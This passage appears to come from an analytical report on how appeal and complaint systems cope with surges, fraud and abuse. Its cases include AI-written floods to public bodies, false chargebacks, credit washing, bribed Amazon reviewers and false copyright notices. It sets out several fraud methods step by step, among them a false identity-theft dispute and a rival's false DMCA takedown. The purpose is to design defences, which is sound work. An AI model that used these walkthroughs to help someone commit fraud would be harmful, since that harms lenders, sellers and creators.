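The formula assumes that appeals arrive independently, but one faulty update can trigger thousands at once, which is when an operator most needs a forecast. In that case, it is more useful to subtract the number of appeals the team can review each day from the number that arrive. If a team can review 1,000 appeals a day and 1,100 arrive every day for 30 days, the backlog reaches 3,000, and someone who files on the last day waits about three days. Clearing that backlog takes another 30 days if arrivals then fall to 900 a day, but 300 days if they fall only to 990.

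### Longer appeals and the cost of reading them

Capacity also depends on how long each appeal takes to review. A team with 10,000 minutes of reviewing time a day can decide 1,000 appeals that take ten minutes each. If appeals get longer and the average review takes 12 minutes, the team can decide only 833. If 900 appeals arrive each day, its backlog then grows by 67 a day, even though nobody is filing more often.

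Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, call a rise in the number of requests quantitative flooding and a rise in their complexity qualitative flooding. They note that rate limits are unlikely to ease qualitative flooding, so a cap of three appeals per account probably won't help if each appeal becomes more complex.

Language models have made long submissions cheap to write. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, the consultant Tom Loosemore describes asking an AI agent whether his band for council tax, a British property tax, was fair. It replied that the band was higher than all his neighbours' and offered to take the matter further. He stopped it there, but estimated that with one more click it could have researched, written and submitted an appeal for about 12p.

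Suppose an official who costs £25 an hour, including overheads, needs half an hour to read such an appeal. Reading it costs £12.50, about a hundred times as much as writing it. Someone could spend £1,000 to produce more than 8,000 appeals, which would cost over £100,000 to read. When appellants had to write their own letters, they often spent more time on an appeal than the official did, which limited how many they sent.

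Reviewers may have to read more than the first letter. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates freedom of information (FOI), the right to ask public bodies for records they hold. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, AI-drafted requests can be very long and repetitive, and people who also use AI to answer the official's questions may reply with more long, complex emails. Some drafts cite made-up rulings, which can take longer to check than real ones because an official has to search widely before concluding that they don't exist.

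### Evidence of AI-written floods

Schmitz and colleagues have made the broadest attempt so far to find out whether such floods are happening. They surveyed government services in 12 countries, including benefits, courts, tax offices and FOI. An AI model with web search proposed 2,288 services, AI models collected and reviewed evidence on most of them, and a human reviewer made the final choice. A service counted as a case only if it met three conditions:

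- AI could plausibly have made submissions easier.
- Demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
- Officials or a reputable outside source had publicly linked the change to AI.

The researchers' final set had 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. The number of requests rose in 60% of the cases, requests became longer or more complex in 90%, and both happened in half. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of cases, the main mechanism was a person using a language model to write the text and handling the rest of the process themselves. The researchers saw no evidence yet of agents navigating government websites on their own.

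Most of the floods came from ordinary people acting in good faith. Some individuals cheated, for instance by using AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits in Brazil. Only a few cases involved organised campaigns, which filed masses of FOI requests or voter registration challenges.

The study can't establish that AI caused any of these surges, or how common they are. Only 25 cases included figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. The 90% figure may partly reflect what officials notice, since a rambling machine-written letter is easier to spot than a machine-filled form. Officials also follow the same news and may borrow each other's explanations, which weakens Schmitz and colleagues' argument that any explanation other than AI would require many bodies to have made the same mistake independently. But the study probably also missed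 many real cases, because it included only those that someone had publicly blamed on AI.

The strain was moderate in most places. The more serious cases involved tax objections, benefit lawsuits and civil claims, where success is worth money or forces officials to act, and where fewer people used to file because filing was difficult. Appeals over suspended seller accounts or video channels that earn money share these features, so platforms should probably expect similar pressure.

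Several UK bodies reported rising pressure in 2026. The clearest figures come from the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Commissioner warns of FOI risk following 83% rise in appeals*, published in September. People filed 1,084 appeals over freedom of information (FOI) responses in 2025–26, up from 593 the year before. The office closed 891, which was 14% more than the year before but 193 fewer than it received. If the same number of appeals arrived again, it would have to close 22% more to keep up.

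The Commissioner reported that 34% of appeals in one three-month period were machine-generated, with individual requesters filing several at a time. Even if that share had held all year, about 370 appeals would have been machine-generated, fewer than the rise of 491. AI therefore can't explain the whole increase unless many machine-written appeals went unrecognised. The Commissioner also cited prominent news stories and greater public awareness as causes. Of the 301 appeals that ended in a formal decision, 77% went wholly or partly in the requester's favour, so an operator that discarded appeals during such a surge could lose many good ones. The office did not publish a separate figure for the machine-generated appeals.

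Reports from later in the autumn are less precise. In November, TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported that complaints to public bodies were growing in number and length, and that many staff blamed chatbots. A week later, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) reported a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints at Newport City Council. Lipson's *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, has said complaints citing fake laws increasingly cause delays.

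Other increases have less to do with AI, or no known cause. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen UK complaint bodies and found a broad rise. He thinks AI is probably involved but calls the evidence circumstantial. He does cite an American study that found signs of AI-written text in 18% of complaints to a consumer finance regulator. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Complaints about adult social care rise 22% annually* (2026) does not mention AI. The ombudsman upheld 77% of the 904 care cases it investigated, which suggests much of its extra work came from people with real grievances.

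### curl and Operation Overload

The software project curl shows how few submissions can overwhelm a small team. curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In 2019 the project began offering rewards for reports of security flaws. These reports raise the same problem as appeals, because a few experts have to read every one.

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se), curl's founder Daniel Stenberg writes that over 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. He blames AI-written reports and worsening human ones. Long, plausible reports did more harm than obvious rubbish, because someone had to work through the argument to find the mistake. Obvious rubbish had never been a serious problem, since the team could dismiss it within minutes.

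In a July 2025 post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg estimated that three or four people read each report, and that each of them spends between half an hour and three hours on it. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, which by that estimate meant between 12 and 96 hours of work. The team had seven members, and some might have only three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could take up all of a volunteer's time that week.

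curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, and the number of reports soon fell sharply. The project had moved to a different reporting site at the same time, so ending the rewards may not explain the whole drop. The drop was also temporary. In daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure*, Stenberg writes that more than one report a day was arriving, four to five times the 2024 rate. These reports were detailed and far better than before. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. A filter for worthless reports would have done little about this second flood, because so many of the reports deserved attention.

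Neither flood at curl appears to have been an organised attack. Some reporters wanted the reward, and Stenberg believed many thought they were helping, though he later complained that some acted in bad faith.

Operation Overload, by contrast, was a hostile pro-Russian campaign that sent false material to newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to verify it. The research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech named it in 2024. Fact-checkers could either spend hours on fakes or risk ignoring a rumour people really believed. Even a successful check could help the campaign, because a published correction might bring an obscure fake to a larger audience.

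Extra staff help much more against an honest surge of appeals than against a hostile one. After a faulty update, only a limited number of people have something to appeal, so a team that works through the queue will eventually finish. Someone who wants to exhaust the reviewers can respond to extra staff by sending more appeals.

### Rushed decisions, missed deadlines and decisions by default

A flood can do serious harm without any visible backlog, so spammers who hope to profit from tired reviewers don't need to create one. If 1,100 ten-minute appeals arrive each day, a team with capacity for 1,000 can keep up by spending nine minutes on each. Its waiting times stay short, but its decisions may get worse. Suppose 38% of the appeals are good, as with the longer form in the earlier example, and that hurrying makes the team wrongly refuse 25% of good appeals instead of 20% and wrongly grant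 10% of bad ones instead of 5%. The team then wrongly refuses 21 more appeals a day and wrongly grants 34 more.

Legal regulators have mostly reported delays. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received an average of 1,024 reports a month about solicitors and law firms in 2023/24 and 1,375 in 2024/25. In October 2025 it received about 2,200. According to the SRA's *Performance report Nov 25 to Feb 26* (2026), its assessment team resolved 54–59% of cases within two months, up from the previous four months but below the 80% target. Legal Futures' *Concerns about solicitors reported to SRA hit new high* said that nobody seemed to know why reports were rising. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, also missed some of its time targets. Legal IT Insider's *Bar Standards Board sees influx of AI-generated complaints against barristers* reported that the board named AI as a contributing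 factor.

Those were internal targets, but many public bodies face legal deadlines. UK authorities normally have 20 working days to answer an FOI request, and they can't refuse one merely because AI wrote it. They can refuse requests that are excessively burdensome, repeat earlier ones or are intended only to disrupt, but someone still has to read a request to decide whether it qualifies. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026) warns that the trend towards AI-generated requests could lead to delays, errors and more complaints.

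Delays can cause further delays because complaints about them add to the reviewers' workload. If one appellant in ten sends a follow-up message that takes as long to handle as an appeal, 900 arrivals become 990, which is almost the team's full capacity.

Some procedures settle a case automatically when the deadline passes. US credit bureaus, for example, must delete a disputed entry that they can't verify in time. Such a rule protects people from endless delay, but it also gives an adversary a reason to flood the queue. Suppose a spam ring appeals 50,000 account bans in a weekend, and 1,800 honest users appeal in the same two days. A team that decides 1,000 appeals a day, in random order, will have decided 30,000 when a 30-day deadline passes. If the remaining appeals succeed by default, the ring gets back about 21,000 accounts without anyone reading its appeals. If they fail by default,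 about 760 honest users lose their appeals without a review. An online platform in the EU would struggle to defend either rule, since the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise appeal decisions.

### Early signs and surge capacity

The backlog alone gives a late and incomplete warning. An operator can watch several other figures, all of which it can usually compute from records it already keeps:

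| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Arrivals stay above 90% of capacity for a week | Demand is close to the point where waits grow steeply |
| The oldest undecided appeal gets older every day | Reviewers are falling behind, perhaps on one type of case |
| Appeals get longer and reviews take more time | Capacity is shrinking although the number of appeals is steady |
| Reviews get shorter while arrivals rise | Reviewers are hurrying |
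| Follow-up messages per appeal increase | Delays or unclear replies are creating more work |
| Many appeals concern one policy or share the same wording | A faulty update, a template letter or a campaign |
| The share of good appeals falls | Mass filing, or a button that has made appealing easier |

Signs of AI writing are less useful. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* lists very formal language, rigid structure, repeated phrases and references to laws that don't clearly apply. An appellant who copies the style of a lawyer's letter would show several of these signs. The guidance also says that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, so the signs are a poor reason to reject an appeal. They may still help an operator understand why reviews are taking longer.

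Surge capacity means extra reviewing that an operator can add quickly. It works best if the operator has planned it in advance:

1. **Forecast the load and leave some room.** The Financial Ombudsman Service expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026), or roughly 1,090 per working day. A yearly total helps with hiring, but an operator also needs an estimate of its worst week.
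2. **Find out whether the appeals have one cause.** If 30,000 people appeal after a faulty update, a team with 100 reviews a day to spare needs 300 days to clear the queue. Reversing the update's removals in bulk can fix the problem in hours and also helps people who never appealed. The operator should first check a sample, in case the update removed some posts correctly.
3. **Calculate how many extra reviews are needed.** The required capacity is arrivals plus the backlog divided by the number of days allowed for clearing it. With 900 arrivals and a backlog of 3,000, clearing the queue in ten days takes 1,200 reviews a day, or 20% more than the team's usual 1,000.
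4. **Bring in people who already know the rules.** The SRA credits redeployed staff with part of its increase in closed cases. New recruits are slower to help, because experienced reviewers have to stop reviewing to train them. Overtime works for a short while, but Stenberg's account of curl's second flood includes his wife's worry about his hours and his own concern for his colleagues.
5. **Make appeals quicker to read.** A form can ask which decision the person is contesting, why it was wrong and what evidence supports this, with a length limit on each answer. Ireland's data protection regulator has asked people to keep complaints short, as Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reported. According to Barnet Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint*, the London council may ask for a shorter version before it begins work on a complaint.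 This saves officials' time but delays people who find writing hard, so a phone call or a reviewer's own summary may be fairer to them.
6. **Tell appellants how long the wait will be, and limit the harm it does.** A realistic date should reduce follow-up messages. The operator can also postpone irreversible steps, such as deleting a suspended user's files, until someone has read the appeal.
7. **Keep checking a random sample of decisions.** A second reviewer with enough time can find out whether hurried colleagues are making more mistakes. Operators may be tempted to drop this check during a surge, to free a few more people for the queue, but without it they can't tell whether faster decisions are worse ones.

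## Testing disputes over payments, credit records and seller accounts

Even a second reviewer with plenty of time can get an appeal wrong if false evidence looks genuine. Banks and credit bureaus usually call an appeal a dispute. A successful dispute can refund a purchase or remove a debt from someone's credit record, so some people with no other wrongdoing to hide commit fraud by lying in one.

### A chargeback on goods that arrived

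A chargeback is a card payment that the buyer's bank takes back from the seller after a dispute. It protects buyers when goods never arrive or a thief uses their card details. Suppose a woman buys a camera for $400, receives it, and tells her bank that it never came. The shop paid $280 for the camera, and its bank charges it $20 for each chargeback.

| Stage | Who is out of pocket | What decides the next step |
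|---|---|---|
| The buyer disputes the payment and her bank refunds her provisionally | Her bank, for $400 | Whether her claim is plausible and in time |
| Her bank takes the $400 back through the card network and the shop's bank | The shop, which has also lost the camera and the $20 | Whether the shop contests the chargeback |
| The shop contests it and her bank accepts the evidence | The shop, but only for the $20 | Whether the buyer objects again |
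| Her bank rejects the evidence | The shop, as before | Whether the shop takes the case to the card network |
| The card network rules | The loser, who usually pays the network's fee as well | The documents both sides have filed |

A successful lie costs the shop $300, and it has to sell three more cameras to recover that. If the shop has gone out of business, its bank usually bears the loss.

The evidence a shop needs depends on what the buyer claims. If she says the parcel never came, the shop needs the courier's tracking record and ideally a signature. If she says a thief used her card, her bank will want to know whether the order came from a device and address she had used before without complaint. If her bank confirmed her identity during the purchase, for example with a code sent to her phone, card networks usually hold the bank responsible for a fraud loss.

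This evidence can't always distinguish her from an honest buyer. A courier's scan proves that a parcel reached an address, but not who picked it up, so the record is the same whether the parcel was stolen from the doorstep or the buyer is lying. Codes have a similar weakness. The *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator that collects complaints about financial firms, says that banks that refused fraud claims on current accounts often cited PINs or text confirmations as proof that the customer had authorised the payment. But most of the customers who complained of fraudulent withdrawals described a scammer, and scammers often persuade people to hand over these codes. Credit-card customers also complained that merchants usually won disputes despite the customers' documents.

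Contesting a chargeback costs money too. If it takes $25 of staff time, contesting the $400 chargeback is worthwhile when the shop's chance of winning is above about 6%. For a $30 phone case, the chance would have to be above 83%. Shops therefore leave many small false disputes uncontested, and the share they contest or win is not a reliable measure of how many are false. Published estimates of false chargebacks mostly come from card networks, payment processors and sellers of dispute software. Some of these firms sell protection against dishonest buyers, so they gain when shops think the problem is large.

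### A false identity-theft claim

A credit bureau collects people's borrowing records and sells them to lenders. Suppose a man in the US has stopped paying a $9,000 credit-card debt. The default can stay on his record for seven years, and he wants it gone sooner.

1. He fills in an identity theft report on a government website and declares that a stranger opened the account. Lying on the form is a crime, but nobody checks the story before he gets the report. He may add a police report, which proves only that he told the police the same thing.
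2. He sends the report to the credit bureau with proof of his identity. US law gives the bureau four business days to hide the entry from lenders, unless it has grounds to refuse.
3. The bureau notifies the card lender, which may then neither sell the debt nor pass it to a collection agency. The man still owes $9,000, but the lender has lost much of its power to make him pay.
4. His credit score rises. A second lender, which can't see the default, lends him $20,000 for a car and bears the loss if he stops paying again.
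5. If the card lender proves that the account was his, the bureau can restore the entry, but by then he has the car.

He could also dispute the entry without mentioning theft and hope the lender fails to verify it in time. *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints*, an article in National Mortgage News, uses the term "credit washing" for disputing accurate entries to take advantage of their removal during an investigation.

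When a borrower falsely claims that someone else opened a credit card in his name, the lender holds most of the evidence that could expose him: the application, the address it sent the card to, and the bank account that paid the early bills. Two years of payments from his own account would be hard to explain. A matching address is much weaker evidence, because a brother who stole his identity might live in the same house. A real victim needs the same forms and may have little to offer except a denial.

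### From 150,000 complaints to over five million

An American who can't get a credit bureau to correct an error can complain to the CFPB. The agency forwards the complaint to the company, which must answer within 15 days, or 60 if it needs longer. The CFPB does not verify complaints itself, which is one of the industry's main criticisms, according to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*.

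The CFPB said in a June 2026 statement that complaints about credit reporting had grown from just over 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. Its annual report puts the 2025 figure at 5.8 million, or 88% of all complaints. Much of the growth is recent. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, reports about 70,000 complaints in January 2023 and over 460,000 in October 2025.

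There were fewer people than complaints, because one form can produce complaints against up to four companies. If every form named four companies, the 5.8 million complaints would have come from 1.45 million forms. People could already do this in 2019, so it explains the growth only to the extent that they now name more companies per form.

The CFPB blames credit repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative entries; influencers who tell their followers to complain; AI tools that file on people's behalf; and new businesses that dispute accurate entries to raise credit scores. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

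On 4 February 2026 the CFPB put warnings in front of its complaint form. They told people to dispute errors with the credit bureau first, and people had to agree to statements about their eligibility before continuing. ProPublica reports that the warnings appeared a week after the credit bureaus' lobbying group wrote to the agency. People already had to declare that their complaint was true, as the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2025) describes, and complaints still doubled the following year. Another declaration is unlikely to deter a credit repair firm that routinely lies, but it may well frighten people who are unsure of the law.

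The June statement also announced that people who open an online account must now verify both an email address and a mobile number, and that anyone helping them must disclose that they're helping. The CFPB is considering whether to let credit bureaus return complaints from people who haven't disputed the entry first, or who appear to be abusing the process. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, notes that the agency didn't specify how it would identify abuse.

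In August the CFPB went further and said it would stop publishing people's own accounts of their complaints. It considered them one-sided, according to *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026). Several ProPublica investigations had drawn on these accounts (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*). The accounts were also among the few materials outsiders could use to judge whether complaints were genuine.

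### The consumer groups' reply

Consumer groups argue that the numbers are high because credit records contain many errors. Chi Chi Wu, the National Consumer Law Center's director of consumer reporting, says in its press release *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) that the law behind the CFPB doesn't require anyone to contact a credit bureau before complaining. According to the press release, more than two million people got relief in 2025, but that figure seems to count complaints, so the number of people was probably lower.

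The groups also object that the new steps send people back to firms that have already failed them. In 88% of the credit-reporting complaints that companies answered in 2025, people said they had first tried to resolve the problem with the company. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) compares consumers' accounts with the credit bureaus' records for complaints made between January 2024 and June 2025. About 90% of people said they had already disputed the entry, but Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian's figure matched or exceeded the consumers'.

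Either Experian confirms disputes too readily or Equifax and TransUnion fail to recognise many of them. The second explanation is plausible. Clyburn (2022), then chair of a House subcommittee, told the CFPB in a letter that the three credit bureaus had discarded at least 13.8 million disputes without investigation between 2019 and 2021 because they suspected that unauthorised third parties had sent them. A consumer whose dispute was discarded would truthfully say that she had disputed the entry, but the bureau might find no record of it. If credit bureaus could return complaints based on their own records, Equifax and TransUnion could send back more than half of theirs.

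Joann Needleman, a lawyer who advises financial firms, told National Mortgage News that real disputes were getting lost among boilerplate ones. That is a serious argument for sorting complaints better, and asking for a phone number is a fairly mild first step. Requiring people to dispute with the firm first is harder to defend when a firm that lost or ignored the dispute has the only record of it. A bill in Congress, H.R. 7588, would add a 60-day wait after contacting the company, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *NCLC’s Chi Chi Wu Testifies in Opposition to Legislation*.

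### Relief rates and the share of false complaints

Companies can close a complaint with an explanation or with relief, which in credit reporting usually means a change to the record. They gave relief in 52% of credit-reporting complaints in 2024 and 40% in 2025. Complaints closed with relief still rose from 1.3 million to 2.1 million at the three large bureaus, because total complaints more than doubled.

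According to ProPublica's analysis, Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and in under 1% in 2025. TransUnion's relief rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October, while Equifax's showed no similar decline.

Differences in regulatory pressure are a more likely explanation for this than a surge in false complaints. People often complain about all three bureaus at once, so Equifax should have seen a similar surge. In January 2025 Equifax paid $15 million to settle with the CFPB and agreed to reform how it handles disputes. Soon afterwards the agency's new leadership froze investigations and dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion. Earlier figures fit this pattern. The CFPB found that relief for people who had already disputed an entry fell from nearly 25% of complaints in 2019 to under 2% in 2021. ProPublica reports that relief rates rose again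 after the agency publicly criticised the bureaus in 2022.

There are other possible causes. The CFPB found that companies had used different definitions of relief, and TransUnion says it now moves poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel, whose results aren't public. Relief is also an unreliable sign that a complaint was true. A bureau may delete an accurate entry because the lender didn't reply, or keep a false one because the lender repeated its mistake. Since these rates predate the February warnings, they can't be used to measure the warnings' effect.

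No one has reliably counted the false complaints. Experian told the CFPB that the vast majority of recent ones were illegitimate, but it had an interest in saying so, because it argued in the same letter that it shouldn't have to answer them individually. The closest available figure is the number of complaints that companies returned because they suspected the consumer of fraud. Companies returned about 469,800 in 2025, or 8% of all the complaints the CFPB sent out, but one credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of those returns.

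If the three bureaus received equal shares of the complaints about them, that bureau suspected fraud in about a quarter of its cases. All other companies combined suspected it in about 1% of theirs. The bureau may be unusually good at spotting fraud or may use the label unusually freely, and the total doesn't show which. The CFPB could find out by checking 400 randomly chosen complaints against the lenders' original documents. If it could resolve every case, it would know the share of false complaints to within about five percentage points.

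### Checking documents with whoever issued them

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, told ProPublica about a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband but appeared on her credit record. It had lowered her score by roughly 85 points. She disputed it twice with the credit bureaus and once through the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. Her next dispute included a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible for it. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it believed the request hadn't come from her.

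Credit bureaus check many disputes with the lender. Clyburn found that between 2019 and 2021 Equifax and Experian referred more than half of disputes to the firm that had supplied the data, and TransUnion referred at least 80%. But he cites critics who say that the lender's check is often perfunctory and that the bureau then adopts the answer without investigating for itself. Staffing helps explain this. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 people to respond to disputes over 38 million entries, which is about 890 entries per person per working day, or one every 32 seconds. The company says it has since hired more people.

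The check is useful only if it includes a question about the evidence. Asking "Did you write this letter?" would expose a forgery, and it would have helped Sheppard. Asking "Does your file show this debt?" would do neither, because the mistake is in the file.

The reviewer should also find the issuer's contact details independently, because a phone number printed on a forged supplier invoice may reach the forger's accomplice. The phone number on the disputed account may also be unreliable, since a thief who takes over an account often changes it first. To confirm that the real customer filed the dispute, the reviewer should use a number that was on file well before the trouble started.

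Confirmation from a document's issuer sometimes proves less than it seems to. The police can confirm that someone reported a theft, but not that it happened. A supplier who confirms an invoice may be part of the fraud. An issuer's failure to reply shouldn't count against the appellant, because the issuer, such as a lender, may just be slow.

Suppose a call to check an invoice costs $7.50 in staff time and one invoice in fifty is forged. Each forgery caught then costs $375. That is worth paying when the dispute is over a seller account with sales of $50,000 a month, but not when it is over a $30 phone case, because refunding the occasional false claim costs less.

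Judging a dispute by its appearance takes even less effort, but it is a much worse test. Clyburn's letter lists the signs that credit bureaus used to spot credit repair firms, including similar ink, fonts and wording, and envelopes of the same size and colour. The CFPB had seen companies dismiss legitimate complaints because people used the agency's own template letters.

### Bribed reinstatements at Amazon

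Even a perfect document check fails if the reviewer has been bribed. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020) describes consultants to independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace. Prosecutors alleged that since at least 2017 the consultants had paid more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors.

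In return, the insiders restored suspended accounts and products, including dietary supplements that Amazon had suspended over customer-safety complaints and household electronics flagged as flammable. They reinstated some listings manually and approved baseless appeals that they had helped to write. The restored sellers and products then brought in over $100 million in sales. Even at a 10% profit margin, that would be $10 million, about a hundred times the bribes.

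The insiders also sold Amazon's internal procedures and details of its algorithms, so the consultants could learn about the decision rule without probing it. According to the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine*, one consultant paid a Seattle employee more than $18,000 for confidential information. Some insiders used their access to suspend competitors' accounts.

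Two of the six defendants had worked for Amazon or its seller support. One took bribes as a support associate in Hyderabad, then became a consultant and recruited his former colleagues. The IRS reported that the other paid contacts in India to reinstate suspended accounts. All five US defendants received sentences, ranging from two years' probation to 20 months in prison. The former Hyderabad associate was still a fugitive when the last two were sentenced, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023).

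### Controls on reviewers

A bribe works best when the seller can choose who reviews the appeal and that person can decide it alone. Software should assign cases at random, hide the seller's phone number and email address from the reviewer, and relay messages between them without revealing who the reviewer is. In the Amazon case, the consultants obtained employees' contact details and shared them widely, so hiding only the seller's details would not have been enough.

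Valuable reversals should also require a second reviewer's approval. Suppose 10 of an operator's 500 reviewers take bribes, and a seller gets his appeal to one of them. If that reviewer can decide alone, the seller will win. If software picks a second reviewer at random, the chance that the second also takes bribes is 9 in 499, or under 2%.

Requiring both reviewers to agree would hurt honest sellers, because a good appeal's chance of success would fall from 80% to 64%, as in the earlier example of Meta's two reviewers. The operator can avoid this by sending disagreements to a third reviewer and following the majority. With the same error rates, a good appeal then succeeds about 90% of the time if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. A bad appeal that starts with a bribed reviewer succeeds about 10% of the time if the other two are honest. This at least doubles the reviewing work, so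 it is better suited to accounts with large sales and to products suspended for safety reasons than to routine cases.

Manual reinstatements can bypass all of this. The system should reject any reversal that has no case number. It should also log every file that staff open, even if they change nothing, because staff can sell information they have only read, and reading leaves no other trace.

Comparing reviewers' reversal rates can expose a corrupt reviewer, but only slowly. Suppose each reviewer decides 400 randomly assigned appeals a month and reverses 20% of them, or 80 on average. A reviewer who sells ten extra reversals a month will average 90, but more than one honest reviewer in ten will reach 90 in a given month by chance. Over a year, the corrupt reviewer will total about 1,080 reversals, while an honest one will rarely exceed 1,040. A lenient reviewer would also stand out, so a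 high rate justifies rereading the cases but doesn't prove bribery.

Rechecking individual decisions is faster. If a separate team re-examines a random tenth of valuable reversals and contacts the document issuers again, it has a 65% chance of picking at least one of the ten sold reversals within a month, and a 96% chance within three. The team should also recheck some refusals. If it questions only reversals, reviewers will learn that refusing is safer, and people with good appeals will lose more often.

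## Handling complaints filed to harm someone else

The Amazon insiders who suspended competitors' accounts abused their access to do it. A seller who knows nobody inside can try to get a competitor suspended by filing a false complaint. Filing is usually free and takes a few minutes, and the victim then has to appeal.

### Why automatic removal pays the attacker

Suppose a marketplace takes down any product that someone reports as counterfeit, and needs five days to decide the seller's appeal. A shop sells €2,000 worth of headphones a day. A rival falsely reports them, and the shop loses €10,000 in sales before it wins its appeal. A quarter of its customers buy from the rival instead, so he gains €2,500 in sales, or €500 in profit at a 20% margin, for ten minutes' work. If staff read complaints before taking products down and caught nine in ten false ones, he could still expect €50 per attempt.

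Waiting for many complaints before removing a post can hide popular harmless posts and leave up threats that few people see. Suppose a platform hides a post once 50 accounts have reported it. Anyone who controls 50 accounts can then hide any post. Even without such abuse, if one viewer in 10,000 reports a harmless post, a post with a million views collects 100 reports and is hidden. A threat seen by 200 people stays up even if a tenth of them report it, because that is only 20 reports.

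### Mass reporting in Vietnam and Bolivia

Meta uses the term "mass reporting" for coordinated efforts to get accounts or content wrongly removed through its reporting systems, typically to silence people. The company removed a Vietnamese network that did this to activists and other critics of the government (Gleicher, 2021, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*). Its members filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against a target, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. Many also ran fake accounts that impersonated their targets, then reported the real accounts as fake, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*. One of the activists, Nguyen Van Dai, said that false reports had got his account suspended five times that year, for about a month each time.

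Meta removed a network in Bolivia with 1,041 Facebook accounts and 450 Pages. *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Franklin and colleagues, 2023) linked the network to the government and the ruling party. Some of its fake accounts had filed large numbers of false reports against news organisations and opposition politicians. A pro-government network in Cuba also urged people to report critics, but had no success, so a large number of reports doesn't by itself guarantee a removal.

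### A false copyright notice, step by step

Copyright complaints suit this attack because US law gives platforms a strong reason to act on them quickly. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a platform that follows a set procedure doesn't owe damages when its users infringe copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains the procedure. If a rival falsely claims that a cook's own recipe video is his, the platform can protect itself from damages by acting on the complaint quickly.

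1. The rival sends the platform a notice. He identifies the video and the work it supposedly copies, gives contact details, and states that he believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. He also declares, under penalty of perjury, that he may act for the copyright owner. He doesn't need to have registered a copyright.
2. The platform takes the video down and tells the cook. The law doesn't force it to, but a platform that ignores a valid notice risks losing its protection from damages.
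3. The cook sends a counter-notice, which is a type of appeal. She gives her name, address and phone number, and declares under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake. She must also agree that a US federal court can hear a case against her.
4. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the rival and waits. It must restore the video after 10 to 14 business days, unless he tells it that he has sued her.

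If a rival files a complaint on 14 December, a cook's Christmas recipe stays offline until after Christmas, even if she sends a counter-notice within the hour. The rival can ignore it.

### The penalty for lying

Section 512(f) of the US Copyright Act makes anyone who knowingly files a false claim of copyright infringement liable for the victim's damages and legal costs. But the victim has to find the person who filed the complaint, sue them and prove they knew the claim was false.

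A ruling from August 2026 shows how hard that can be. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Massachusetts, posted excerpts from recordings of city meetings. The local public-access television station sent YouTube three takedown notices about fifteen of these videos, and YouTube temporarily disabled the group's channel days before a local election. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026), the court held that the station's sincere belief was enough, even if its analysis was unreasonable. The foundation, a digital rights group, represents Channel 781 and plans to appeal.

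The legal scholar Eric Goldman takes the ruling as a sign that most such suits are futile. In *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, he imagines a sender defeating a suit by testifying that he considered fair use (the right to use some copyrighted material without permission) and decided it probably didn't apply. The court's rule has some merit, though, because a stricter one would expose photographers without lawyers to damages for misjudging a difficult doctrine.

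Lies about ownership may escape the penalty. Goldman's *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (2025) describes a company that used copyright notices to remove a competitor's washing machines from Amazon. The court held that Section 512(f) covers false claims of infringement but not false claims of ownership, and the competitor also had to pay $27,000 in legal fees over a related claim. The law isn't settled, because another court that year accepted a claim against a man who said he owned the rights to all of Shakespeare's plays. Lying about one's authority to send a notice can be perjury, but Goldman writes that nobody has ever been prosecuted for perjury over it.

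### Why victims may not send a counter-notice

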